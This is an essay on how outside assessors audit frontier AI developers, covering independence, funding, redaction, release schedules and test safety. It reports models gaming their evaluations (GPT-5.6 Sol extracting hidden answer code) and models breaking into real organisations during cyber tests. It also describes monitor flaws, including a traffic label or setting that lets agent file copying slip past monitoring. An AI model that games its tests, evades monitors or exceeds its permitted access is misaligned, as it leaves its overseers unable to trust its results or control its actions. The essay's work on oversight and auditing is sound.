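Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security company, says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He argues that employee-level access gives assessors as many documents as employees have, and that a small team also designing its own tests will spend most of its time keeping up with them. In his experience, auditors of large systems find real problems in the areas they reach, and people then read too much into their silence about everything else.

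The Hugging Face investigation supports him. Three readers had six days to cover 1,300 transcripts, an average of about 72 a day each. Roughly 1,000 of the transcripts arrived for the last two days, which raised the load to about 170 a day each. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. A million tokens of ordinary English is about 750,000 words, or 50 hours of reading at 250 words a minute. Working ten hours a day for all six days, the three together could have read three or four transcripts of that length in full.

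If each of the six people on METR's team at Anthropic works 220 days a year, the team has 1,320 person-days a year. That is about 20 times what the three earlier engagements took altogether, which was about 65 person-days (15 for the first exercise at Anthropic, 18 for the Hugging Face investigation and 32 for the monitoring exercise at OpenAI). With that much time, the team can examine several safeguards in depth, though it will spend some of it writing reports and waiting for answers.

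Whether six people can find a problem depends on how common it is. If staff mishandle one monitoring alert in 50, assessors who review 100 alerts chosen at random have an 87% chance of finding at least one mistake. If staff mishandle one in 5,000, the chance is 2%. AI analysts can search more of the records, but people then have to check their work, as the OpenAI investigators found. For rare failures, assessors do better to work out where the system might break and test those parts directly.

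Six people can therefore investigate specific claims well, but they can't certify a whole laboratory. Krell would still rather have the programme than not, and wants the number of assessors to grow as the models become more capable. In the meantime, each report should list the parts of the company the team didn't examine, ideally using the coverage map.

Hiring may limit that growth more than funding does. METR secured commitments of about $71 million in six months in 2026, but few organisations have people who can do this work. The Indian Express reports that one proposal under discussion would stop evaluators embedded at one laboratory from working at another at the same time. METR has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it would need two separate teams if the rule applied to individuals, and would have to leave one of the companies if it applied to whole organisations.

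### Lessons from banks and nuclear inspection

Anthropic compares its programme to banking supervision, in which regulators permanently station examiners at the largest banks. Krell thinks the comparison counts against Anthropic, because those banks get teams of resident examiners whose staff rotate and whose practice has been studied for decades. Banks also can't pick their examiners, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI choose who assesses them.

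Permanent inspectors can see how a company behaves on an ordinary day as well as when it is expecting visitors. They can notice when a safeguard has weakened over several months and check whether a fix still works after the next update. For these reasons, Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessment of AI developers, with detailed public reports at least every quarter and a targeted investigation after any serious incident. Where that isn't feasible yet, they would accept repeated visits whose length can change as questions arise. The Hugging Face investigation worked this way, though nobody had planned it. Charnock and colleagues also discuss unannounced assessments, which would be much easier to arrange for assessors who already work on site.

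Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries aren't diverting nuclear material to weapons, work under tighter restrictions. They can visit only agreed "strategic points" within declared facilities. They need the country's consent to be appointed, and it can have them escorted. So OpenAI has a respectable precedent for escorting assessors and approving each one. But the agency's task is much narrower than that of someone looking for unknown problems in an AI company, who often can't say in advance where they will need to look.

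The longer inspectors stay, the more reason they have to keep the relationship pleasant. There are already signs of this pressure in AI. Wijk and colleagues write that METR depends on strong working relationships with companies, and that they worried about discouraging developers from inviting investigators in future. They say these concerns affected judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. They felt this pressure after six days on site, and a resident team will make such calls for years about people it knows personally.

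Rotation is one remedy. If two of the six assessors left every six months, nobody would stay longer than 18 months, and at least four would always have six months' experience or more. Faster rotation would give assessors less time to make friends but also less time to learn the company's systems, which is much of the reason for placing them there.

A cooling-off period also helps reduce an assessor's incentive to go easy on a developer they hope to work for. In the United States, some senior bank examiners must wait one year before taking paid work from a bank they supervised. Charnock and colleagues cite this rule in discussing how to keep an AI developer's trade secrets from its competitors, but the restriction should cover jobs at the developer itself as well as at its rivals.

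The third remedy is to have someone who has never worked on site review the findings before publication. This reviewer should see the confidential evidence as well as the draft, and check whether the on-site team has softened anything or accepted an explanation too easily. The developer may resist clearing one more person to see its secrets. The case for this review is strongest when the developer redacts most of the important evidence, as Anthropic did in November, because nobody else outside the company can then check the assessors' reasoning.

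## Agreeing on independence, payment and publication

Anthropic could remove so much of METR's evidence in November because its agreement with METR let it redact anything that wasn't public. Developers and assessors negotiate such terms before the work starts, when the developer has the stronger position because it owns the models and few laws require it to give anyone access. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that companies "can almost dictate terms" to evaluators.

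Evaluators have tried to agree on minimum conditions. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter of September 18 with more than 100 signatories, calls for assessors who are independent of the developer and control their own reports. It also calls for openness about methods and terms, protection from retaliation, and the same access as senior risk staff. Even the Forum's leaders don't always get these conditions. In November, Transluce, which founded and chairs the Forum according to Transluce's *Governance* page, accepted an assessment at OpenAI with no public results on internal-only models.

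### Scope

Charnock and colleagues point out that security testers and their clients agree on rules of engagement before testing starts. An AI contract should likewise name the systems, the questions, the dates and anything the assessor must leave alone. Otherwise a developer can narrow the work once it becomes uncomfortable, or an assessor can examine systems unrelated to safety.

Scope can also shrink without a change to the clause. SecureBio, for example, planned a smaller assessment of Astra because it had only a few days.

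A workable rule is that neither side can reduce the scope alone, and the assessor may follow a finding anywhere within the named risk area. The report should give the original scope, every change and who asked for it, and what the assessor didn't examine. For example, METR said in its summary on Claude Opus 5.5 that it hadn't assessed the model's alignment. Otherwise, some readers would probably have assumed that it had.

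The developer shouldn't be able to influence the result by choosing who is on the assessment team, either. It can reasonably reject a team member who fails a security check, but should give its reason in writing. Mother Jones also objects that OpenAI can dictate different terms to each assessor. A published standard contract would make those differences visible and save both sides some drafting.

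### Payment

The usual danger is that an assessor, even on a fixed fee, may soften a finding to get next year's work. The contract should therefore set the fee before testing starts, tie payment to dates rather than to the developer's acceptance of the report, and run for at least two years.

There are four main ways to fund the work:

| Who pays | Advantage | Weakness | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
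| The developer | Money arrives quickly | The assessor fears losing a client | Long contract; limit on the share of income from one developer |
| The assessor, from grants | The developer can't stop the money | Donors may own stakes in AI companies, and grants run out | Publish donors' stakes and the value of free computing |
| A pooled fund | No single company controls the money | Companies may together prefer lenient assessors | A board without developers chooses the assessors |
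| A public body | Assessors can work with classified information | Budgets are slow and politicians may interfere | Legal independence and a duty to publish |

METR relies on donations and refuses payment from AI companies. But the companies give it free access and tokens, which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. Free access and tokens are worth money, so an assessor that accepts them should publish an estimate of their value and pay for anything it uses outside the assessment.

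Refusing payment doesn't guarantee an auditor control over the summary of its assessment. The Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that METR assessed Opus 5.5 under an unpaid agreement, but Anthropic could still review and edit the summary. METR approved the final version.

Grants can also create conflicts of interest. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that many of the Forum's members depend on donors and staff with close ties to the AI industry. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, has questioned METR's independence because of its links to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR replies that it takes no money from AI companies' executives either, but that rule would still allow donations from investors in those companies. These links justify asking for more disclosure, but they don't show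 that METR has softened any of its work. In November, it publicly disagreed with Anthropic about a warning threshold.

A pooled fund would make an assessor less financially dependent on any one developer. An assessor that gets 60% of its income from one developer loses all of that income if the developer drops it. If six developers contribute equally to a fund and one leaves, the fund loses about 17%, spread across every assessor it supports. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes such a fund, with the Frontier Model Forum bringing in its founding members and providing the first money. The Forum could collect the contributions quickly, but it shouldn't choose who receives them because it is the developers' own association.

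For routine assessments, a pooled fund with an independent board looks like the best of the four. Until one exists, developers will have to pay for some of the work themselves or leave it to the few organisations with large grants.

### Anthropic's choice of Accenture

On the day of the Forum's letter, Anthropic announced that it would pay the consulting firm Accenture to place evaluators inside the company. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will test models and safeguards and assess alignment. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that Accenture will bring its knowledge of how businesses use AI in practice to the evaluations. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work.

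Anthropic is funding Accenture directly because of the "importance and urgency of this work", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. In the long term, Anthropic would prefer pooled or government funding. Meanwhile, it plans to try different funding arrangements with different evaluators, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic, ACN To Invest $1B Each In Frontier AI Evaluation*. Accenture may also do similar work for other developers.

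The direct payment doesn't by itself break the Forum's conditions. The signatories object to payment that depends on the findings, and nobody has reported a term like that here. They also want funding that an assessor can count on after an unflattering report, so it matters a lot how easily Anthropic could end the contract.

The clearer problem is meeting their condition that assessors "should not have other significant commercial business" with the developer. In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) announced a joint business group with Accenture and plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on Claude. That business looks significant. Accenture makes money when its clients adopt Claude, so a finding that Claude is unsafe could cost it sales even if Anthropic never pressured it. Faculty would have the same problem if it assessed OpenAI instead, because Accenture had announced a similar partnership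 with OpenAI a few days earlier (Constellation Research, *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale*, 2025).

A large consultancy can probably hire evaluators faster than a non-profit can, and the field badly needs more of them. But NPR found that neither company had acknowledged the conflict in its press releases. At a minimum, they should publish the value of their other business and make sure nobody at Faculty earns more when Accenture sells more Claude.

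Two American heart associations let experts with ties to a relevant drug company discuss a treatment guideline but not vote on the recommendations those ties affect (Bak-Coleman 2026, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*). As a similar safeguard, faculty could run tests and publish the results, while an assessor with no business ties to Anthropic decides what the results mean for its safety claims.

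### Conflicts of interest

The international ethics code for accountants lists several threats to an auditor's judgement, of which three matter most here. Self-interest means the auditor stands to gain or lose from the result, as Accenture does. Self-review means the auditor is judging their own earlier work. Familiarity means the auditor is too close to the client's people to doubt them.

Lawmakers have banned the worst conflicts of interest. In the United States, a firm that audits a listed company can't also keep its books, design its financial systems or run its internal audit. The partner in charge must hand the audit over to someone else after five years. If one of the firm's auditors becomes the client's chief financial officer, the firm may have to wait a year before it can audit that client again.

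Disclosure covers many of the remaining cases. Before taking on a client, and every year afterwards, an American audit firm must describe in writing any relationship that might reasonably affect its independence. It must also discuss the effects with the client's audit committee.

The nearest equivalent in AI is AEF-1, the Forum's December 2025 standard, which includes a checklist of possible conflicts. One question is whether evaluation staff work for the developer or its direct competitors while evaluating it. Bak-Coleman points out that someone who left the developer last month, or who is waiting for a job offer from it, can truthfully answer no. He gives two examples involving METR. In one, an evaluator was discussing a job with Anthropic during the assessment that METR published in November. In the other, a METR report that covered OpenAI credited a former OpenAI employee, and the checklist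 didn't mention the earlier job.

Calling METR "captured" on this evidence, as Bak-Coleman comes close to doing, seems too strong. His source for the job talks is METR's own disclosure, so METR told readers more than the question required. But a standard shouldn't depend on assessors volunteering what it forgot to ask. He notes that *PNAS*, a scientific journal, asks about competing interests from the previous 48 months. AI assessors could adopt the same period and cover:

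- jobs, consulting and job talks
- investments and donors' investments
- close relatives and friends at the company
- the same ties to its competitors

An assessor's ties to a developer's competitors matter because a conflict of interest can also make the assessor too harsh. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire is now assessing OpenAI. Nobody has shown that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire, and AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose the stake if Anthropic still holds it. However, AEF-1 only rules out control by the developer under assessment, so a rival could control the assessor without breaking that rule.

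The contract also has to specify what happens when an assessor discloses a connection to the developer. Anyone who starts discussing a job with the developer should leave the assessment that day. People who worked there within the past year could explain how its systems operate, but shouldn't judge their old team's work. Charnock and colleagues warn against excluding everyone with an earlier connection, because too few people have the expertise.

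### When a red-teamer judges their own tests

Suppose a red-teamer wrote 60 of the 200 attacks in a developer's jailbreak test, and the model resists 196 of the 200. A year later, the developer asks the same red-teamer whether the test shows that the safeguards work.

The red-teamer's thinking has the same gaps as the test. If they never thought of spreading an attack over several conversations, they probably won't notice that the test has no such attacks. Letting them judge only the other 140 doesn't help much, because they would still compare those with their own idea of a good attack.

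An assessor who built a test for the developer can explain to another assessor how they built it, or look for new ways to attack the model, but someone else has to decide whether the test is good enough. Under the Institute of Internal Auditors' standards, internal auditors who check an activity they were responsible for in the previous 12 months are presumed to lack objectivity. For AI tests, it makes more sense to bar the builder from judging the test for as long as the developer uses it.

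A colleague of the person who built a test would share fewer of the builder's blind spots but might not want to embarrass their organisation, which is why audit bans usually cover the whole firm. In AI, it is practical to ban a whole firm from judging a test that its staff built, but banning it from all work for that developer would usually exclude too much expertise. The developer should record in its coverage map who built each test.

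### Confidentiality

A developer won't share much without a confidentiality agreement, but a vague one can stop an assessor from explaining why a report is incomplete. The agreement should list the kinds of information it protects and say when each protection ends. It shouldn't cover the existence of the assessment, its terms or the list of refused requests. The Forum's signatories also want assessors to be able to speak to the company's board promptly and without filtering, so the agreement has to allow that.

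Assessors also have secrets, such as their test questions. *Position* (2025), a paper on privacy in AI evaluation, argues that readers can't fully trust an assessor's independence or results if the assessor has no privacy. A developer that has seen the secret questions can't easily prove that it didn't train on them, so the contract should forbid such training.

### Redaction

The Forum's signatories would allow redactions only for a limited time and only to protect critical interests in intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security and public safety. Under these limits, a company couldn't remove a finding merely because it is embarrassing, but there is still plenty of room to argue about which interests are critical.

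Suppose an assessor finds that a developer's monitoring system misses some attempts by AI agents to steal files. The draft report reads:

> The monitor missed 14 of 40 attempts to copy files to an outside server, because it ignores any traffic labelled "nightly-backup".

The label is a sensitive detail, because anyone who knows it can get past the monitor. The rest of the sentence is unfavourable but gives an attacker little help. An acceptable edit would be:

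> The monitor missed 14 of 40 attempts to copy files to an outside server, because it ignores traffic with a certain label.

The assessor should add: "The company removed the label's name for security reasons. This doesn't affect our conclusion, and we will publish the name once the company has fixed the flaw."

An unacceptable edit would be:

> The monitor caught most attempts to copy files to an outside server, and the company is continuing to improve it.

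This is literally true, since the monitor caught 26 of the 40, but it omits the 35% failure rate and a flaw that an agent could exploit every time. If the contract lets the developer insist on the change, the assessor should add: "The company removed the failure rate and its cause over our objection, and readers shouldn't take this passage as evidence that the monitor works."

The example resembles a real flaw that METR found at Anthropic, where changing one setting relabelled an agent's traffic and removed it from all monitoring. METR was able to describe the problem in a public report, which suggests that companies can tolerate considerable detail.

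Redaction is harder to agree on when the sensitive detail is the finding itself. Zvi complains in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of what might slow Anthropic's AI research. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and that helping others go faster would increase the risks METR was worried about. He also accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

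His reasons would probably fit the Forum's list, so narrower grounds alone wouldn't have solved this problem. METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether its own findings depended on the redacted material, according to the translated summary in uncutnews' *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*. Every contract should include that right and also let the assessor state whether the missing evidence made the conclusion more or less favourable, because that is useful even to readers who can't see the evidence.

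A workable procedure gives the developer ten working days to correct factual errors and mark passages for removal, with a reason for each. If the two sides disagree, an outside lawyer they chose at the start can decide within a week. Redactions of security flaws should end once the flaws are fixed or after 90 days, a period security researchers commonly allow, unless the lawyer agrees to an extension.

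### Publication

If an assessor has no right to publish, the developer can keep the findings private. It can also promise publication and then keep asking for changes until the report is out of date. The assessor should therefore be free to publish once the redaction period ends, whether or not the developer has replied.

Charnock and colleagues discuss a weaker arrangement, an exit clause that lets the developer block the findings but still requires disclosure of the assessment's purpose and dates. A nervous company might accept its first assessment on those terms. Readers could also learn something from a blocked report if they were told that the developer had blocked it. For example, if one report in five is bad for the developer, and developers block half of the bad reports and 5% of the others, a blocked report has a 71% chance of being bad. But readers still wouldn't know what was wrong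 or how serious it was, so developers shouldn't keep an exit clause after a first trial.

### Legal protection and court orders

Testing a model often means doing things its ordinary terms of use prohibit. In 2024, researchers signed an open letter asking AI companies for a safe harbour, meaning a promise not to punish good-faith testing. 01net's *Lettera aperta per la ricerca e valutazione indipendente dell'AI* reports that the terms of popular models, including those from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, often prohibited such research at the time, and that companies could suspend a researcher's account with no formal appeal. At a workshop that year, Deb Raji of the Mozilla Foundation also listed a lack of protection against retaliation as a barrier for auditors, according to Freedom to Tinker's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations (Part 2)* (2024).

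A developer can easily protect an invited assessor by promising in the contract not to sue or suspend anyone for good-faith testing within the agreed scope, or for reporting the results through the agreed process. An honest mistake, such as opening the wrong file, shouldn't end the protection if the assessor reports it promptly. The developer's security team also needs the list of test accounts, or its automatic systems may block them anyway.

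A developer's promise not to sue the assessor binds only the developer. If a model under test breaks into another company's computers, that company can still sue, and prosecutors can still bring charges. The contract should specify who pays for the assessor's legal defence and any damages. A small non-profit that has to carry this risk alone may avoid the most realistic tests.

Courts and regulators can also demand an assessor's records. This could well happen, since the US Federal Trade Commission is already investigating AI companies. If the contract doesn't cover such demands, the assessor may hand over too much or have to choose between breaking the contract and breaking the law.

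Charnock and colleagues suggest that, if someone demands the developer's sensitive material, the assessor notify the developer where the law allows and ask for the material to be treated confidentially. Two working days is a reasonable deadline for the notice, and the developer should pay for any objection it makes. The same duties should apply to the developer if someone demands the assessor's secret questions. Neither side should be able to use the clause to delay a lawful report to the authorities, and the contract should expressly preserve whistleblowers' rights.

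### Ending the engagement

If a developer can end an assessment at any time, it can do so right after a bad finding. Even if it never does, the assessor knows that it could and might hold back bad findings as a result.

Either side should be able to end the agreement with 30 days' notice and a written reason. The developer can suspend access at once after a serious security breach, but it should still have to explain why in writing. If the developer ends the agreement early for any other reason, it pays the rest of the fee. The assessor keeps the right to publish what it has found so far, along with the date and reason the agreement ended. Confidentiality and legal protection should continue after that, because a lawsuit or court order may come years later.

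None of this obliges the developer to invite the assessor back. Bak-Coleman lists the promise of future access among the pressures that AEF-1 can't address, and a contract for a single assessment can't address it either. A two-year agreement postpones the problem. A public record of which assessors a developer dropped, and after which findings, would discourage retaliation.

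## Scheduling external tests around a release

Even an assessor with a good contract may have too little time. A near-final model is ready only shortly before launch, when a delay would lose the developer sales and let competitors catch up. The developer's engineers are also still training the model and adjusting the filters, so assessors may finish testing one version just as the developer releases another. Starting earlier leaves more time to test and to fix what the assessors find, but the model will change more before release.

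### How long assessors have had

*Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, collects the test windows that developers and assessors have disclosed. Models without a disclosed window are missing. Some entries could be wrong, because an AI model did much of the research and miclchen spot-checked it. The table adds later reports from METR, SecureBio and NPR.

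| Model and release | Assessor | Window | Limits and conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days | Earlier checkpoint |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days (OpenAI) or three weeks (METR) | METR wrote "only three weeks" |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Three weeks | Didn't assess alignment or misuse |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AISI and Apollo | Less than a week | Early version for UK AISI; Anthropic acknowledged "fairly short notice" |
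| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days | None listed |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days | None listed |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days | Two pre-release checkpoints; results on agent tasks less conclusive |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 | METR | Not stated | METR doesn't consider its measurements robust |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | SecureBio | 4 business days | Smaller assessment than usual |

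Calendar days overstate the working time in some of these windows. SecureBio had GPT-5.5 from April 2 to April 9, which included only six weekdays. METR had the longest window, for GPT-5. It got access four weeks before release and had 17 weekdays between receiving the first checkpoint and sharing preliminary results. The 2026 windows are shorter than those from mid-2025, but there are too few to call this a trend, and the assessors differ.

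Limited time and changing versions made it hard for Apollo Research to evaluate Claude Opus 4.6. According to miclchen, Apollo received one checkpoint on January 24 and another two days later, and Anthropic released the model on February 5. Apollo gave no formal assessment because it expected the necessary experiments to take a long time to develop.

More testing time won't always produce a clear answer. METR (2026) had the final checkpoint of GPT-5.6 Sol and a version without safeguards, but the model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR estimated that the model could complete tasks of about 11 hours half the time if cheating counted as failure, and of more than 270 hours if it counted as success. Discarding the attempts with cheating gave an estimate of 71 hours, with a 95% interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR also worries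 that future models may learn to evade monitoring, and says that traditional pre-release testing can't settle this because doing so requires deep access to internal systems.

### Twenty business days

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) is a voluntary way for developers to comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers that sign it promise to give their own teams and independent external evaluators enough time to design or adapt tests, debug them, run them and analyse the results. As an example, the code says at least 20 business days is appropriate for most of the serious risks and testing methods.

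The 20-day figure isn't a strict minimum, and a developer could argue that a familiar test needs less. It also covers design and debugging, which assessors can partly do before the final checkpoint exists. Ten days with the final model might therefore be enough after ten days of preparation on an earlier one, but three or four would be much harder to defend.

### What UK AISI planned in 2024

UK AISI was already worried about short windows in 2024. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes three tiers of testing:

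- **Light:** automated tests that take a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and reporting.
- **Standard:** manual work, including some expert red-teaming, over one to two weeks.
- **Elevated:** full red-teaming, and sometimes studies of how much the model helps people with a dangerous task, over several weeks.

Worrying or surprising results in one tier would trigger the next. Staff would write the methods and a draft of the report before they received the model. The institute was also considering doing most of its testing on an earlier "proxy" model, but thought it was still an open question how similar the two models had to be.

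Preparing the methods in advance is still good advice, but the tiers look harder to use now. Three working days with Opus 4.6 left time for little beyond light tests, so a worrying result could hardly have led to a full investigation before release. Automated test scores are also a less reliable guide to whether more work is needed, since models such as GPT-5.6 Sol cheat on the tests. Because developers now use powerful models internally before launch, some decisions come earlier than the schedule assumed.

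Access before release isn't guaranteed either, even for a government institute. In September 2026, Anthropic kept its Mythos 5.1 model out of UK AISI's pre-release testing, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. Earlier testing had led Anthropic to change its defences. UK AISI could still find problems after launch, but people would already be using the model.

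### One-off, periodic, triggered or continuous

Charnock and colleagues compare ways of timing on-site assessments, and most of the trade-offs also apply to remote tests.

| Timing | Main cost | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| One-off | Negotiation and set-up each time | Anything that changes afterwards, and problems the developer avoids by inviting assessors only when it expects good results |
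| Periodic | Staff time even when little has changed | Changes between visits, and ordinary behaviour if the staff prepare for the visit |
| Event-triggered | Assessors on call, and disputes over what counts as an event | Gradual changes, and events the developer doesn't report |
| Continuous | Permanent staff on both sides | Problems the assessors overlook because they have grown too close to the company |

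Suppose two assessors visit for 15 working days every quarter. They would work 120 person-days a year, compared with 440 if both stayed all year. The visits leave gaps of about ten weeks, so a weakness that appears at a random point in a gap goes unexamined for five weeks on average. That delay may be acceptable for a safeguard that rarely changes, but not for monitoring agents whose permissions change every week.

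For most remote tests, the best combination is probably a full assessment before each major release, smaller ones at fixed intervals, and extra tests after important changes. One-off assessments are most useful for trying a new method or a new partner.

Developers and assessors should agree in advance which changes call for new work. The EU code has a list, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, and UK AISI and Charnock and colleagues suggest similar ones. Together they cover:

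- further training, new tools, or more computing power for each answer
- new uses of the model, or wider permissions for internal agents
- a change to a safeguard or monitor, or evidence that one has failed
- a serious incident or near miss involving this model or a similar one
- outside discoveries, such as a new jailbreak method, that make the old tests out of date

Under the code, a developer that deliberately changes a model in one of these ways must finish reassessing it before releasing the change. It must also update its report on its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. Between full assessments, it runs lighter tests at points set in advance, such as after a certain amount of training.

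A trigger can call for repeating only some of the tests. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) generally uses GPT-5.5's safety results for GPT-5.5 Pro, which is the same underlying model using more parallel computing. OpenAI tests Pro separately where it thinks the extra computing could materially change the risk. This seems reasonable, but an assessor should check decisions to reuse results, because the developer saves time each time it makes one.

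Many triggers are visible only inside the company, so the contract should require the liaison to report each one within, say, two working days. It should also let the assessor decide whether the trigger affects any earlier conclusion.

### A 30-day calendar

Suppose a developer has 30 working days between a near-final checkpoint and the decision to release it. Settling contracts and accounts beforehand makes a large difference:

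| Stage | Set-up after the model arrives | Set-up done beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts and accounts | Days 1–5 | None |
| Testing | Days 6–20 | Days 1–15 |
| Factual review of the findings | Days 21–25 | Days 16–20 |
| Fixes and retests | Days 26–30 | Days 21–30 |

Five days is very little time for fixes and retests. If engineers take four days to repair a filter, external testers have one day to retest it. With ten days, they would have six days and could report a second failure in time for another repair.

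### When the developer replaces the checkpoint

Suppose the developer did no set-up in advance and, at the end of day 15, replaces the checkpoint with one that has had more training in coding and comes with a new filter. By then, the external testers have spent ten of their 15 testing days on a version the developer won't release.

Restarting the tests would take 15 days, plus five for review. Only 15 days remain, so the decision would be at least five days late, with no time for fixes. Keeping all the old results would save time, but the report would describe the wrong model. The assessors need to work out which results still apply.

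The EU code has a useful test for whether a model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already passed a full assessment. The developer must not expect the new model to cause harm in materially different ways. Its scores on quick benchmarks must be no higher, within a negligible margin of error. The developer must also know of no difference, such as in training or safeguards, that is likely to raise the risk materially. A half-tested checkpoint doesn't qualify as the comparison model, so the developer can't use this rule to skip the remaining tests. But assessors can ask the same questions about each result from an earlier checkpoint.

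External assessors need a written list of the changes and continued access to the old checkpoint, so they can run the same short set of tests on both versions. Suppose the old version solves 60 of 100 tasks and the new one solves 66. If the assessors treat these as separate samples, the difference has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. Because the tasks are the same, they can instead look only at those where the result changed. If the new version solves ten tasks that the old one failed and fails four that the old one solved, the standard error is about 4 points.

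The 6-point rise could be due to chance, but the versions may still differ in capability. The code calls for a wide safety margin when measurements are uncertain, so the assessors should rerun any test where a small improvement would matter.

The ten days of work might divide like this:

| Work on the old checkpoint | Days spent | Does the result still hold? | Days to redo or check |
|---|---|---|---|
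| Biology tests put the model above the danger threshold | 4 | Probably: coding practice is unlikely to have removed the ability | 0.5 |
| AI-research tests put it just below the threshold | 3 | No: better coding could take it over | 3 |
| Jailbreaks against the old filter | 2 | No: the filter is new | 2 |
| Review of the developer's test methods | 1 | Yes: the methods haven't changed | 0 |
| Comparison of the two checkpoints | – | – | 0.5 |

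After a model has had more training, earlier evidence that it can do something dangerous is generally safer to rely on than evidence that it can't. Results from safeguard tests go out of date soonest. Red-teamers can start quickly by replaying the old jailbreaks, but even if these all fail, they also have to try new ones, because the new filter may only have learned to recognise the old ones. Tests of the model's behaviour, such as whether it deceives its users, also need rerunning if the new training could have changed that behaviour.

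The extra work takes six days. Together with the remaining five days of testing and five days of review, the outsiders need 16 days, one more than they have. To keep five days for fixes, the developer would have to postpone its decision by six working days. If the developer had settled the contracts and accounts beforehand, the outsiders would have finished their tenth day of testing on day 10. They would then have 20 days left, enough for the same 16 days of work and four days of fixes and retests.

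### Protecting the schedule

A standing agreement with each regular assessor covers confidentiality, payment, security checks and publication, so a new release needs only a short note on scope and dates. The developer should also test the assessors' accounts before the model is available.

Assessors can use older checkpoints to debug their software, train graders and find out which tests are too easy. Charnock and colleagues point out that testing these checkpoints can happen alongside training without delaying the release. A cautious developer can begin by running the assessor's tests on the checkpoints itself, though the assessor would then have to share the questions. Early scores don't replace tests of the final model, but they make surprises less likely in the last few weeks before release.

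The developer also has to reserve time for retests, give assessors the right version and keep their accounts open. A configuration issue kept UK AISI from checking OpenAI's final safeguards for GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. A brief check at delivery, using a few requests that the safeguards should block, might have exposed the issue in time to fix it.

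Some releases already have a gap between government clearance and launch, which a developer could use to have outsiders retest the final configuration. Callahan's *GPT-5.6 Can Game Its Safety Evaluations. The Government Cleared It Anyway* reports that the US government cleared GPT-5.6 on June 26, 2026, and that the model went live on July 9.

Both sides should also agree, before testing starts, on what happens if the outsiders haven't finished by the decision date. A workable rule is:

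1. If the release depends on the claim they are testing, the developer postpones it or limits the model to a small group of users.
2. If it doesn't, the developer may go ahead, but its system card lists the test as unfinished.
3. If the developer delivered the model late or replaced it, the deadline moves by the number of days the outsiders lost. If the assessor caused the delay, the deadline stays where it is, and the developer can ask another assessor to finish the work.

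Developers may object that the first point lets a slow assessor hold up a valuable product. The third point reduces that risk, and so does a limited release, which brings in some revenue and feedback while testing continues. Under the EU code, a developer that can't find a qualified outside evaluator has to consider the added uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. A developer should treat an unfinished test the same way.

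## Running tests safely with shared responsibility

Before a test starts, somebody has to supply the test environment and check that it is cut off from the internet. Somebody also has to watch the run, stop it if it goes wrong, and tell anyone it harms. When a developer tests its own model on its own machines, one company does all of this. With outside assessors, two or three organisations share the work, and each may assume that another has done the checking.

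Safety matters most in tests of hacking ability. In a capture-the-flag exercise, the model has to break into a mock computer network and retrieve hidden text. Assessors usually switch off the filters that block cyberattacks, so if the mock network is connected to the internet, the model may attack real companies. In 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google all attacked real companies in tests involving Irregular, a cybersecurity evaluator.

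### Four developers and one supplier

On July 30, Anthropic disclosed three incidents involving Claude. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that six test runs reached three real organisations. In the worst case, Claude got into a database containing several hundred rows of live data. Irregular had built the misconfigured test environment, but Anthropic had written the instructions, which told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access.

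Neither company knew about the open connection, and nobody tested for one. Anthropic blames a misunderstanding, and in *Addressing Recent Incidents* Irregular promises a clearer process for agreeing on each test's set-up, but neither company explains what it thought the other had checked. Anthropic's instructions show that it believed the network was sealed. Irregular probably believed the same, since it says the access was unintentional.

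The two companies also describe the instructions differently. Irregular says the instructions for one of the tests included the target's name and internal addresses. Anthropic says none of the prompts stated which systems were in scope. Both accounts can be true, because a prompt can identify the target without saying which other systems are off limits.

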